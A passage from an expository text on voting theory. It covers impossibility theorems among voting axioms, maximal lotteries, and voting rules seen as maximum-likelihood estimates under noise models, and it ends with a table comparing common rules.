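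| Voters | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 219 | – | Only A and D are defensible, and D is the Condorcet loser, so A wins |
| 245 | 26 A D B E C voters join | A is still among the winners, and one more ballot, if necessary, makes it the only one |
| 238 | 7 D A C E B voters leave | Only B and D are defensible, and D cannot win, so B wins |
| 261 | 23 B D E A C voters join | B is still among the winners, and one more ballot, if necessary, makes it the only one |
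| 254 | 7 D B A C E voters leave | Only D is defensible, so D wins |

D cannot win in the third row because the seven voters who just left ranked it first. If D won without them, positive involvement would make it a winner with them too, but A was the only winner when they were included. The last row leads to a contradiction for the same reason. D must win there because it is the only defensible option, but seven voters who ranked D first have just left, and B was the only winner when they were included. The tie-breaking ballots, which the voter totals leave out, change each margin too little to affect which options are defensible in the third and last rows.

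The theorem still holds if a rule may need more voters to break a tie. If it may need up to ten, for example, we can replace every voter in the proof with ten copies. The theorem also holds if independence of clones replaces the Condorcet loser axiom. With three options, minimax satisfies all four original axioms. Holliday had earlier proved them incompatible for four options, but only for rules that depend only on the order of the margins by size. We don't know whether some other rule for four options could satisfy them.

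### Four ways to give one up

Each of the four axioms has a well-known rule that violates it and satisfies the other three:

| Rule | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Condorcet consistency | It passes over a Condorcet winner with narrow victories for an option with a bigger total margin |
| Minimax | Never electing a Condorcet loser | It elects D in the 27-voter election because D's defeats are all by one vote |
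| Ranked pairs | Positive involvement | Two B D A C voters make B lose |
| Split Cycle | Resolvability | B and D tie in the four-option example |

If every voter must rank all the options without ties, minimax satisfies resolvability only in a version that breaks ties between worst defeats by comparing the next-worst ones. For Split Cycle, suppose we triple every ballot in the four-option example. The margins become 39, 33, 27, 21, 15 and 9. Adding one more ballot changes each margin by at most one vote, so their order stays the same and Split Cycle still leaves B and D tied.

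Defenders of minimax think a Condorcet loser can be a reasonable choice if its defeats are all narrow. Supporters of ranked pairs and Schulze can argue that violations of positive involvement occur only with unusual patterns of margins, which voters could hardly predict. That argument is a better reply to the worry about strategy than to the complaint of a voter whose first-place vote made their favourite lose.

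A group that must finish with one winner cannot really give up resolvability. If it adds a tie-breaker that always names a single winner, the combined rule automatically satisfies resolvability, so it must violate one of the other three axioms. Tossing a coin does not solve the problem either, because the same proof shows that no rule satisfying the two Condorcet axioms can guarantee that an extra first-place vote never lowers an option's probability of winning.

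### Reinforcement against independence of clones

Ranked pairs and Split Cycle satisfy both independence of clones and Condorcet consistency, but independence of clones conflicts with reinforcement. Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, but clones can split the vote under plurality and help the original candidate overtake a rival under Borda.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) shows that the conflict extends beyond scoring rules, even if we require only that options that win in both groups also win in the combined vote. The result assumes that the rule treats voters alike, that duplicating all the ballots does not change the outcome, and that adding the right ballot can break any tie. It also assumes a weak form of continuity, and that a lone voter choosing between two options does not get only the worse one.

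The proof uses six sets of ballots over three options, A, B and C, in which A and B must both win. In one set, half the voters rank A C B and half rank B C A. C is a clone of B, so the result must match a two-way tie between A and B, and A must win. C is also a clone of A, so B must win too. By reinforcement, A and B both win in every mixture of the six sets. These mixtures fill a solid region in the space of possible vote shares. If a large electorate's vote shares are well inside that region, one extra ballot cannot break the tie, which contradicts the assumption that some ballot always can.

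People who favour scoring rules must give up independence of clones. This matters little if the list of options is fixed and contains no near-copies, and reinforcement is valuable when districts count their votes separately. If anyone can add options, a rule that rewards or punishes near-copies is a serious problem, and reinforcement is the better axiom to drop. Dropping it also makes Condorcet consistency possible. Approval voting satisfies both reinforcement and independence of clones only if everyone who approves an option also approves its clones. The theorem does not cover rules that choose by lottery. One of these, maximal lotteries, satisfies independence of clones, Condorcet consistency and the half of reinforcement that the theorem uses, which is that whatever both groups choose is also chosen in the combined vote.

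## Choosing by lottery: maximal lotteries

A voting rule can give each option a probability and draw the winner at random. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that no option or other lottery beats on average in head-to-head votes. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965. Fishburn (1984) arrived at it independently and studied it in more detail in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*. Researchers in several other fields have rediscovered it since.

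### A game in which each player names an option

Suppose two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first the margin of x over y. If that margin is negative, the first pays the second. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss.

A Condorcet winner is a safe option to name because it never loses. No option is safe in the four-option example, where D beats A by 13, B beats C by 11, A beats C by 9, C beats D by 7, A beats B by 5 and B beats D by 3. A player who always names B loses 5 each time to an opponent who names A.

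Players can protect themselves by choosing at random. If one player uses the lottery $p$ and the other uses $q$, the expected margin is

$$\text{margin}(p, q) = \sum_{x, y} p(x)\, q(y)\, \text{margin}(x, y).$$

A lottery $p$ is maximal if this number is at least zero for every $q$. Checking $p$ against each single option is enough, because its result against any lottery is an average of its results against single options.

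John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. By the theorem, either the first player has a lottery that at least breaks even against every lottery, or the second player has one that comes out ahead against every lottery. The second case is impossible because the first player could copy the second player's lottery, and a lottery always breaks even against itself. So the first player must have a lottery that at least breaks even against every lottery.

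*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) calls this the Condorcet game and defines each player's payoff as the share of voters who prefer that player's option. A maximal lottery guarantees an average payoff of at least one half. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) states the same guarantee for a randomly drawn voter, who prefers the lottery's choice to the opponent's at least half the time, however the opponent chooses.

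### The lottery for the four-option example

In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by 5, B beats D by 3 and D beats A by 13, so a lottery over these three gives A 3/21, B 13/21 and D 5/21. It remains to check that C cannot beat this lottery:

| Opponent names | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | (13 × −5 + 5 × 13) / 21 = 0 |
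| B | (3 × 5 + 5 × −3) / 21 = 0 |
| C | (3 × 9 + 13 × 11 + 5 × −7) / 21 ≈ 6.4 |
| D | (3 × −13 + 13 × 3) / 21 = 0 |

The lottery is maximal because no option beats it, and it gives C no chance of winning. B has the highest probability because only A beats B, and A loses heavily to D.

If the number of voters is odd and they all rank every option without ties, there is exactly one maximal lottery. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds it quickly even when there are many options. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) shows that a lottery over a few options can come close to maximal. The number of options required depends on how close the lottery must be, not on how many options there are in total.

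### The axioms that single out maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries satisfy the first half of reinforcement, which requires the combined vote to choose any lottery that both groups choose. When the groups combine, their margins add, so a lottery that at least breaks even against every option in both groups also does so in the combined vote.

The other half can fail when several lotteries tie. Suppose three voters rank the options A B C, B C A and C A B, and another three rank them A C B, C B A and B A C. Each group's only maximal lottery gives every option a one-third chance. When the two groups are combined, every head-to-head vote is a tie, so every lottery is maximal, including the one that always elects A.

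Lotteries avoid the conflict between the first half of reinforcement and Condorcet consistency because a lottery rule does not have to pick one winner from a cycle. In the nine-voter proof, the six voters in the cycle give each option a one-third chance, while the other three elect A with certainty. The two groups choose different lotteries, so reinforcement does not constrain the combined vote. This makes the axiom weaker for lotteries, because two groups seldom arrive at exactly the same probabilities.

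*Composition-consistency* is the stricter clone axiom that a variant of ranked pairs satisfies. Suppose three clones replace D in the four-option example, and they form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin. Independence of clones requires only that A, B and C keep their probabilities of 3/21, 13/21 and 0. Composition-consistency also requires the clones to divide D's 5/21 in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options, so each gets 5/63. If D instead has one clone, and a majority prefers D to that clone, D keeps the whole 5/21.

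Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies composition-consistency and this half of reinforcement, given some technical conditions. The rule is also Condorcet-consistent, although neither axiom mentions head-to-head votes. The original theorem described a profile only by the share of voters with each ranking. In 2026, Brandl and Brandt proved it for finite numbers of voters, with a weaker continuity condition. They also tested which assumptions the theorem needs, by finding other rules that satisfy the rest:

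| Assumption dropped | Another rule that satisfies the rest |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Maximal lotteries calculated from the cubes of the margins |
| Composition-consistency | Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot and elects its first choice |
| A lone voter choosing between two options does not get only the worse one | Maximal lotteries calculated from reversed ballots |
| If several lotteries tie, some extra ballot leaves only one | A tie among all lotteries on every profile |
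| Continuity | Maximal lotteries, leaving out those at the edge of the set when several tie |
| Any mixture of two chosen lotteries is also chosen | Only the maximal lotteries whose probabilities are all rational numbers |

The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of options. If the supply is finite and includes at least five options, another rule satisfies both axioms but on some profiles also chooses lotteries that are not maximal. Even then, any rule that satisfies both axioms chooses only lotteries that are approximately maximal. Brandl and Brandt leave open whether the theorem needs the assumption that duplicating all the ballots changes nothing. In the original setting, it also remains open whether the theorem needs an unlimited supply of options or the condition about mixtures.

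For rules that use rational probabilities, a second version of the theorem replaces composition-consistency with independence of clones and a weak form of Condorcet consistency. This version may persuade more people, because they can accept its axioms without a view on how to divide probability among clones.

### Turning out to vote

Maximal lotteries also avoid one version of the no-show paradox. Let $p$ be a maximal lottery before a voter arrives and $q$ one afterwards. Without the new ballot, $q$ can at most break even against $p$, because $p$ is maximal. With it, $q$ at least breaks even, because $q$ is now maximal. The ballot therefore cannot lower $q$'s margin against $p$, so the voter is at least as likely to prefer a draw from $q$ to a draw from $p$ as the reverse.

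This guarantee covers only which result the voter prefers, not how strongly. A voter may still regret voting if $q$ usually gives a slightly better result but sometimes a much worse one. Brandt (2017) reports in *Rolling the Dice* that no Condorcet-consistent lottery rule can prevent such regret for every voter once there are four options and 12 voters.

### Leaving the decision to chance

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig concede that most people would probably object to choosing a president by lottery, but reply that, apart from ties, maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. Random dictatorship, by contrast, uses chance whenever two voters have different favourites.

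Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated elections in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* to see how much randomness to expect. With five options and 501 voters, one option was certain to win in 75% of the elections, and nearly all the rest had a lottery over three options. With 21 options, one option was certain to win in 31% of the elections, and the average lottery included 2.9 options. Real political elections have Condorcet winners more often than these simulations.

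Chance is easier to accept when a group makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, such as where to have lunch or which song to play next. A group can also avoid a random draw by treating the probabilities as shares of a budget or of time. Maximal lotteries have repeated uses in AI too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses them to compare AI models, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models towards a maximal lottery.

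These replies do little to help a group making one important decision. In the four-option example, such a group has a one in seven chance of electing A, which loses to D by 13. Every other option also loses to at least one option, but a group that dislikes risk may still prefer to choose B without a lottery.

A lottery doesn't stop majorities from objecting either. Zeckhauser, in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, showed that if people vote on lotteries as well as options, cycles appear whenever the lotteries are serious contenders. For example, suppose three voters have the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, and the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance. The first two voters would both gain if C's chance went to B instead. The expected margin between the two lotteries is still zero, because the third voter would lose as much as the other two gain together. Maximal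 lotteries avoid the cycles by averaging over all the voters instead of counting how many prefer each lottery.

### Perverse responses

Ranking an option higher can reduce its probability of winning. Suppose 5 voters rank A B C, 2 rank B C A, 3 rank C A B and 1 ranks C B A. A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1, so the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/9, B 1/9 and C 5/9. If the last voter moves A above B, A beats B by 7. The probabilities become 3/11, 1/11 and 7/11, so A's chance falls from 33% to 27%.

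In the game, a player who names C loses only if the opponent names B. When A beats B by a larger margin, B becomes a worse option to name, so C becomes safer. The voter who raised A ranks C first, so the change gives them a better lottery even if they still prefer B to A.

Defenders can reply that A is still three times as likely to win as B. The failure also requires a cycle. Brandt's *Practical Preferential Voting Rules* lists eleven voting paradoxes and marks maximal lotteries as free of all of them, but puts the entry for extra support in brackets. The brackets are necessary because a voter who raised A to help it win has made A less likely to win.

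Another example from Brandl, Brandt and Stricker is just as strange. If 49 voters rank C A B, 48 rank A B C and 3 rank B C A, C wins with probability 94%, B with 4% and A with 2%. B is twice as likely to win as A, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. An older version of the rule counts every head-to-head win equally, whatever its margin, and gives B a probability of one third. Among the versions that Fishburn considered, only the one that uses the margins never chooses a lottery that could be replaced to benefit some voters without making others worse off.

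Adding an option can also help one that was losing. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), A beats B by two votes to one and is certain to win. Adding a third option creates a cycle and raises B's probability of winning from 0 to 1/3. This cannot happen if the new option has no chance of winning. For example, removing C from the four-option example leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

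### Random dictatorship and permanent minorities

If 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, a maximal lottery always elects A. Under random dictatorship, one voter chosen uniformly at random decides, so B wins 49% of the time.

Brandt replies that majority rule satisfies more people on average. If two of three voters prefer A, always choosing A satisfies two thirds of them, while random dictatorship satisfies five ninths on average. But the difference almost disappears when the two sides are nearly equal. With 51 voters against 49, majority rule satisfies 51% and random dictatorship an average of 50.02%, so letting a large minority sometimes win lowers average satisfaction very little. A better argument for the maximal lottery in that case is that random dictatorship can impose an option that a majority strongly opposes.

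Random dictatorship also gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, because a ballot counts only if the group draws it, and then its first choice wins. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that it is the only rule that has this property, treats voters alike and never elects an option if every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

Under maximal lotteries, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking when there is no Condorcet winner. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example in which two voters rank A B C, two rank B C A and one ranks C A B. A wins with probability 3/5, and B and C with probability 1/5 each. If one of the B C A voters submits C A B instead, C's probability rises to 3/5 and A's falls to 1/5, so the likeliest winner is now that voter's second choice instead of their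 last. When there is a Condorcet winner, no single voter can gain in this way.

Random dictatorship protects against strategic voting but gives up good compromises. Suppose three voters rank A B C, one ranks B A C and one ranks C A B. The rule gives A a probability of only 3/5, although a majority ranks it first and nobody ranks it last. It also violates composition-consistency, because it ignores how voters rank the options below their favourite. Suppose three voters rank A B B2, one ranks B B2 A and two rank B2 B A. Four of the six prefer B to its clone B2, but B2 is twice as likely to win, because the rule ignores how the three voters who rank A first rank the clones.

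Whether maximal lotteries or random dictatorship is better can depend on how much voters like a compromise. If three voters rank the options A D B C, B D C A and C D A B, D is the Condorcet winner and a maximal lottery always elects it. Suppose each voter values their favourite at 10, D at 1 and the other two options at 0. Random dictatorship is worth 3.3 to each voter on average, against 1 for D, so all three would rather draw a ballot at random. If each voter values D at 9 instead, all three would rather have D. The rankings are the same in both cases, so each rule gives the same probabilities in both.

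## Voting rules as estimates of a correct answer

The arguments so far assume that a ballot states what a voter wants. Condorcet also treated ballots as evidence about which option is best. If some options really are better than others and voters sometimes misjudge them, a voting rule can combine the ballots much as a statistician combines imperfect measurements. With two options, this idea leads to the Condorcet jury theorem: if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is almost certain to be right once the group is large enough.

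The approach suits questions that have a correct answer. When several search engines rank web pages for the same query, some pages are more relevant than others. Crowdsourcing companies pay several workers to label the same image because any one of them may be wrong.

### Condorcet's noise model

A *noise model* gives the probability of every possible ballot for each possible correct answer. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) reconstructs the one Condorcet had in mind in 1785. This model assumes that the options have a true ranking. A voter compares every pair of options and gets each comparison right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half. If the answers form a cycle, the voter starts again. Statisticians call this the Mallows model.

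Suppose a ballot disagrees with the true ranking about $k$ of the $N$ pairs. Its probability is proportional to

$$p^{N-k}(1-p)^k = p^N\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k.$$

Each disagreement therefore multiplies the probability by $(1-p)/p$, which is 2/3 when $p$ is 0.6. If the true ranking is A B C, a voter submits A B C 28% of the time, A C B or B A C 19% of the time each, B C A or C A B 13% each, and C B A 8%.

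Voters make their mistakes independently, so we can multiply the probabilities of their ballots. If the correct ranking has $K$ disagreements in total with the ballots, the probability of those ballots is proportional to $((1-p)/p)^K$. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the answer that, if correct, would make the ballots most probable. Here it is the ranking with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking. This holds for every $p$ above one half, so we don't need to know exactly how reliable the voters are.

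In the four-option example, the ranking D A B C has 121 disagreements with the ballots and B D A C has 123. If all rankings were equally plausible before the vote, D A B C is $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as likely as B D A C to be the true ranking when $p$ is 0.6, and 81 times as likely when $p$ is 0.9.

### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest winner

A group that needs one winner wants to know which option is most likely to be the best. That is not always the option at the top of the likeliest ranking, because an option's chance of being best is the sum of the chances of all the rankings that put it first. In the four-option example, the chances are:

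| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.6$ | 15% | 32% | 0.4% | 53% |
| $p = 0.52$ | 25% | 33% | 14% | 29% |

D A B C is the most likely ranking in both rows, but B is the option most likely to be best in the second row. Of the four most likely rankings, two have B on top and only one has D on top. When voters are barely better than chance, these rankings are almost equally likely, so the two with B on top have a higher combined probability than the one with D on top.

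B is also the Borda winner, which explains the result. When $p$ is very close to one half, each disagreement lowers a ranking's likelihood by almost the same small amount. An option's chance of being best then depends on the average number of disagreements over all the rankings that put it first. Across those rankings, each pair of other options appears equally often in both orders, so these pairs add the same amount whichever option is first. The options therefore differ only in how many times voters rank another option above them, and that number is smallest for the Borda winner.

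Young points out that the option that beats all others head to head is not always the most likely to be best, although Condorcet believed it was. Borda sometimes gives a better estimate. In the seven-voter example from the section on Borda, C beats both A and B by 4 to 3, but A beats B by 6 to 1. If $p$ is 0.55, A has a 44% chance of being best and C has 40%. C overtakes A once $p$ is above about 0.59. On this view, the choice between the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner depends partly on how reliable the voters are.

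### Which rules are likelihood estimates

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, started with familiar rules and asked whether any noise model would make each one a maximum-likelihood estimate. They assumed that, given the correct outcome, ballots are drawn independently from the same distribution. Without independence the question is trivial, because every rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate under a model in which voters never cast a set of ballots that makes the rule choose the wrong outcome.

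When ballots are independent given the correct answer, a rule that estimates that answer must satisfy reinforcement. If A is the answer that makes each of two groups' ballots most probable, then A also makes the combined ballots most probable, because their probability is the product of the two groups' probabilities. Condorcet-consistent rules all violate reinforcement, so none of them can be an estimate of the correct winner in this sense. Instant-runoff voting can't be one either, because it also violates reinforcement. In the two 13-voter districts that showed the two-round runoff violating reinforcement, A wins each district but is eliminated first when the districts vote together.

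Every scoring rule can be treated as an estimate of the best option. Suppose the chance that a voter puts the best option in place $i$ is proportional to $2^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the number of points for that place. Multiplying these chances over all the ballots gives a number proportional to 2 to the power of the option's total score, so the option with the highest score is the most likely to be best. Borda with three options gives 2, 1 and 0 points, so a voter puts the best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7.

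Some rules that cannot estimate a winner can still estimate a ranking:

| Rule | Can estimate a correct winner | Can estimate a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda and other scoring rules | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | No | Yes |
| Instant-runoff voting | No | Yes, if the number of voters has a limit |
| Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs, Bucklin | No | No |
| A scoring rule for the winner, with Copeland ordering the rest | Yes | No |

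(Bucklin counts first places, then adds second places, then third, until some option is on more than half the ballots.)

Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia show in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that a neutral rule can be a maximum likelihood estimator of the correct ranking exactly when each ballot gives points to every possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. The points a ballot gives a ranking correspond to the logarithm of the ballot's probability if that ranking is correct. Kemeny, for example, gives a ranking one point for each pair of options that it orders the same way as the ballot.

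Instant-runoff voting needs a stranger noise model. If the correct ranking is A, B, C, ballots with B first must be rarer than ballots with A first, and ballots with C first must be rarer still. The gap between B and C must be so large that one extra first place for C outweighs everything the other ballots show about A and B. This gap must grow with the number of voters, so no single model works for electorates of every size.

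The fact that a rule gives the best estimate under some noise model is therefore only a weak reason to choose it. The simplest model for plurality is also hard to believe, since it assumes that a voter who fails to put the best option first is just as likely to put it last as second.

Failing the test for winners is not a serious objection either, because that test excludes Condorcet's own model. Even if we know which option is best, the ballots in his model are not independent, because they all depend on the unknown true order of the other options. Choosing the option most likely to be best can therefore violate reinforcement. In the example from the section on Kemeny, two groups each elect A but elect B when they vote together. If $p$ is 0.7, A is the option most likely to be best in each group, with probabilities of 62% and 72%. When we combine the ballots, B is most likely to be best,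 with a probability of 62%. As with Kemeny, this happens because the groups agree on A but support different rankings. Supporters of Condorcet methods can therefore accept the statistical approach and still reject reinforcement for winners.

A voting rule can also be justified without a noise model. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) describes a related approach that gives each election the result of the closest profile with a clear consensus. Minimax fits this approach because it chooses the option closest to being a Condorcet winner.

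### How many voters it takes

A rule may be a good estimator without being the best one for any noise model. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many ballots a rule needs to recover the whole true ranking with high probability under the Mallows model. Kemeny, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest. Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze don't need many more, because they all return the majority ranking whenever the head-to-head results form a ranking.

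With enough voters, the pairwise majorities are likely to form a consistent ranking. For every pair, the better option's expected margin is at least $2p-1$ of the electorate, so a wrong majority quickly becomes unlikely as the electorate grows. The number of voters required grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. With $p = 0.6$ and ten options, 341 voters are enough for a 95% chance that every pairwise majority is correct. With a hundred options, 576 are enough.

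The number of voters plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of options, because it has to rank even the worst options by their first-place votes, and they get very few. With twenty options and the same $p$, the worst option comes first on about one ballot in 6,600 and the second worst on one in 4,400. The number Borda needs grows at most slightly faster than the square of the number of options.

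This comparison makes plurality look worse than it is if the group wants only a winner. In the same example, the best option comes first on a third of the ballots and the second best on 22%, so plurality needs few ballots to tell them apart. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a study by Chierichetti and Kleinberg in which plurality was close to optimal at finding a single correct option. But the results show that Conitzer and Sandholm's classification is a poor guide to accuracy. Plurality passes both of their tests but can need an enormous number of ballots to recover the ranking. Copeland and ranked pairs recover it quickly, even though they fail both tests.

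### Approval ballots

Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, studied voters who each form a noisy ranking and approve its top $k$ options, where $k$ is the same for everyone. Under the Mallows model, the approval winners are exactly the options most likely to be best. To see why, suppose A has more approvals than B. Swapping A and B in any possible true ranking with B on top gives a ranking with A on top that fits the ballots better. The rankings with A on top therefore have a higher total probability than those with B on top, so A is more likely to be best.

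The Mallows model measures a voter's error by the number of pairs of options they rank in the wrong order. Procaccia and Shah also tried four other measures, and under each of them approval voting can pick an option that isn't the most likely to be best. Suppose two voters approve B and C, a third approves A and D, a fourth approves A and B, and a fifth approves A and C. A, B and C tie with three approvals each. But if we measure error by the number of positions in a voter's ranking that hold the wrong option, B and C are more likely than A to be the best. Approval voting misses this difference because it ignores which options are approved together.

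The loss seems small in practice. Procaccia and Shah used rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, who had ordered four images by number of dots or four positions of a sliding puzzle by distance from the solution. They counted the top two options in each ranking as approvals. A rule fitted to the workers' pattern of errors in 90% of the data found the correct best option more often than approval voting, but by at most 4.5%.

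When voters choose how many options to approve, that number may also indicate how much they know. A worker who marks two images out of ten probably knows more than one who marks eight. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) adapts the Mallows model to such ballots. If the model treats all options and voters alike, the most likely answer is the one with the most weighted approvals, where each ballot's weight depends on how many options it approves. Ordinary approval voting, which gives every ballot the same weight, is a special case.

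### Errors that do not fit the model

Mao, Procaccia and Chen found in the data from the dots and puzzle tasks that real mistakes can look quite different from the Mallows model. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore looked for rules that find the truth under many noise models, given enough voters. All scoring rules do so, as do Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze, whenever a ballot becomes less likely with each additional pair in the wrong order, however quickly the probability falls.

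This can change if errors follow a different pattern. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah give an example in which the true ranking is B A C. Four ninths of the voters submit B A C, three ninths submit A B C and two ninths submit A C B. A majority ranks A first, so Kemeny, Copeland and instant-runoff voting all put A on top, however many people vote. The rule that returns the most common ballot gives the correct ranking. Within a very large family of rules, only this rule finds the truth under every noise model in which ballots farther from the truth are less likely, whatever the measure of distance.

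That guarantee is of little use with an ordinary number of ballots. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, so in most groups no two voters would submit the same one. The example also requires an unusual pattern of mistakes. Nobody submits B C A, which has one pair in the wrong order, while two ninths of the voters submit A C B, which has two. If rankings with fewer pairs in the wrong order are more common, the familiar rules are safe.

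Correlated errors are a more serious problem, because extra voters may not correct them. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models an opinion leader who influences otherwise independent voters. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time when judging alone but sometimes copies a leader who is equally reliable. If voters copy the leader more than one time in six, fewer than half of them are likely to be right when the leader is wrong. The majority of a large group is then right only when the leader is, so it is no more reliable than a single voter.

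*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) surveys results showing that a majority can still find the truth even when voters are correlated, provided the average correlation becomes small as the group grows. Negative correlation can even help, because voters' different mistakes cancel out. An organizer who can choose the voters therefore has a reason to pick people with different sources of information. In most public elections, nobody can choose the voters, and many of them follow the same news.

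### Disagreement about values

Every result so far assumes that there is a correct answer. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explicitly assumes that each question has an independent fact behind it, such as the weight of an ox. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis and colleagues doubt that political elections have such a fact, because voters' opinions are subjective. If some voters want lower taxes and others want better hospitals, neither group has misread a true ranking, so calling the smaller group's ballots errors would be a poor reason to overrule it.

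One reply is that the same formulas can be used without assuming that a correct answer exists. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* states a theorem that a rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model exactly when it maximizes the voters' total utility for some way of assigning utilities to ballots. For example, Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points can stand for logarithms of probabilities or for how much a voter gains from each option. The utility interpretation keeps the formula but gives up the original justification, so anyone who uses it has to find another reason why a second choice is worth half as much as a first.

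Another reply is that many choices involve both facts and values. Residents choosing between flood defences may disagree about how well each would work and how much a view of the river matters. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026), which studies votes on how to spend public money, still assumes that everyone would value the projects alike if they knew the truth. It leaves for future work the case where people know the same facts but want different things.

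Noise models can also describe people who misjudge their own interests. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour, 2026) gives each voter their own utilities and treats the voter's ranking as a noisy report of them. The voter fills the ballot from the top, each time choosing among the remaining options with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is an option's utility and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model, used by AI developers for pairwise comparisons, to whole rankings.

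Alipour compares the highest possible total utility with the total that a rule achieves in the worst case. For Copeland and Borda, the ratio is at most

$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and 5.1 when it is 5, however many options there are. Plurality's ratio grows at least in proportion to $e^{\beta}$ or the number of options, whichever is smaller. Without noise, the usual worst-case analysis favours plurality over both rules, because a ranking can hide any difference in strength of preference. With noise, strong preferences show up as more consistent rankings across voters, and Copeland and Borda can use that information. The result needs no shared truth, but like score voting it requires that we can add up different people's utilities.

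## Choosing a rule when every rule violates something

The impossibility theorems show that no rule satisfies every attractive axiom, and people can use the statistical approach to justify a rule only if they accept its model of how voters make mistakes. A group that has to vote must still choose a rule, so this table compares the main ones when there are four or more options.

| Rule | Majority | Condorcet winner | Condorcet loser | Monotonicity | Reinforcement | Participation | Positive involvement | Clones | Later-no-harm |
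|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two-round runoff | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instant-runoff | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Baldwin, Nanson | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
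| Minimax | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval, score voting | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If marked alike | No |
| Majority judgment | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | If marked alike | No |

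The reinforcement column covers winners, not complete rankings. The runoff entries assume that the same people vote in both rounds. For the last two rows, the first three columns refer to the rankings behind the ballots, and the rules in those rows are safe from clones only if voters give clones the same marks. The table omits maximal lotteries because several axioms need a different definition for lotteries.

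Most of the entries come from results in earlier sections. For positive involvement, the following example shows that Copeland, Kemeny and Nanson all fail. Suppose A beats C and D by 9 votes each, C and D each beat B by 3, B beats A by 5, and C beats D by 1. A wins under Kemeny and Nanson and ties with C under Copeland. If four more voters join who rank A first and B second, B beats every other option by one vote, so A no longer wins under any of the three rules.

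### Why counting the entries is no help

Plurality and Split Cycle have the most "Yes" entries, with six each. But four of plurality's six (monotonicity, reinforcement, participation and positive involvement) follow from the fact that it adds up points. Condorcet consistency implies the majority axiom but rules out reinforcement, participation and later-no-harm, so no Condorcet method could get more than six. Without the column for positive involvement, which participation already implies, plurality, Split Cycle, ranked pairs and Schulze would all tie.

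The count also gives every axiom the same weight, which few people think is right. Felsenthal (2010) surveyed 17 rules in *Review of paradoxes afflicting various voting procedures* and judged Copeland and Kemeny the most desirable, largely because they avoid the paradoxes that Felsenthal considers most serious. Each has only four "Yes" entries here, and someone more worried about clones would reject both because they fail independence of clones.

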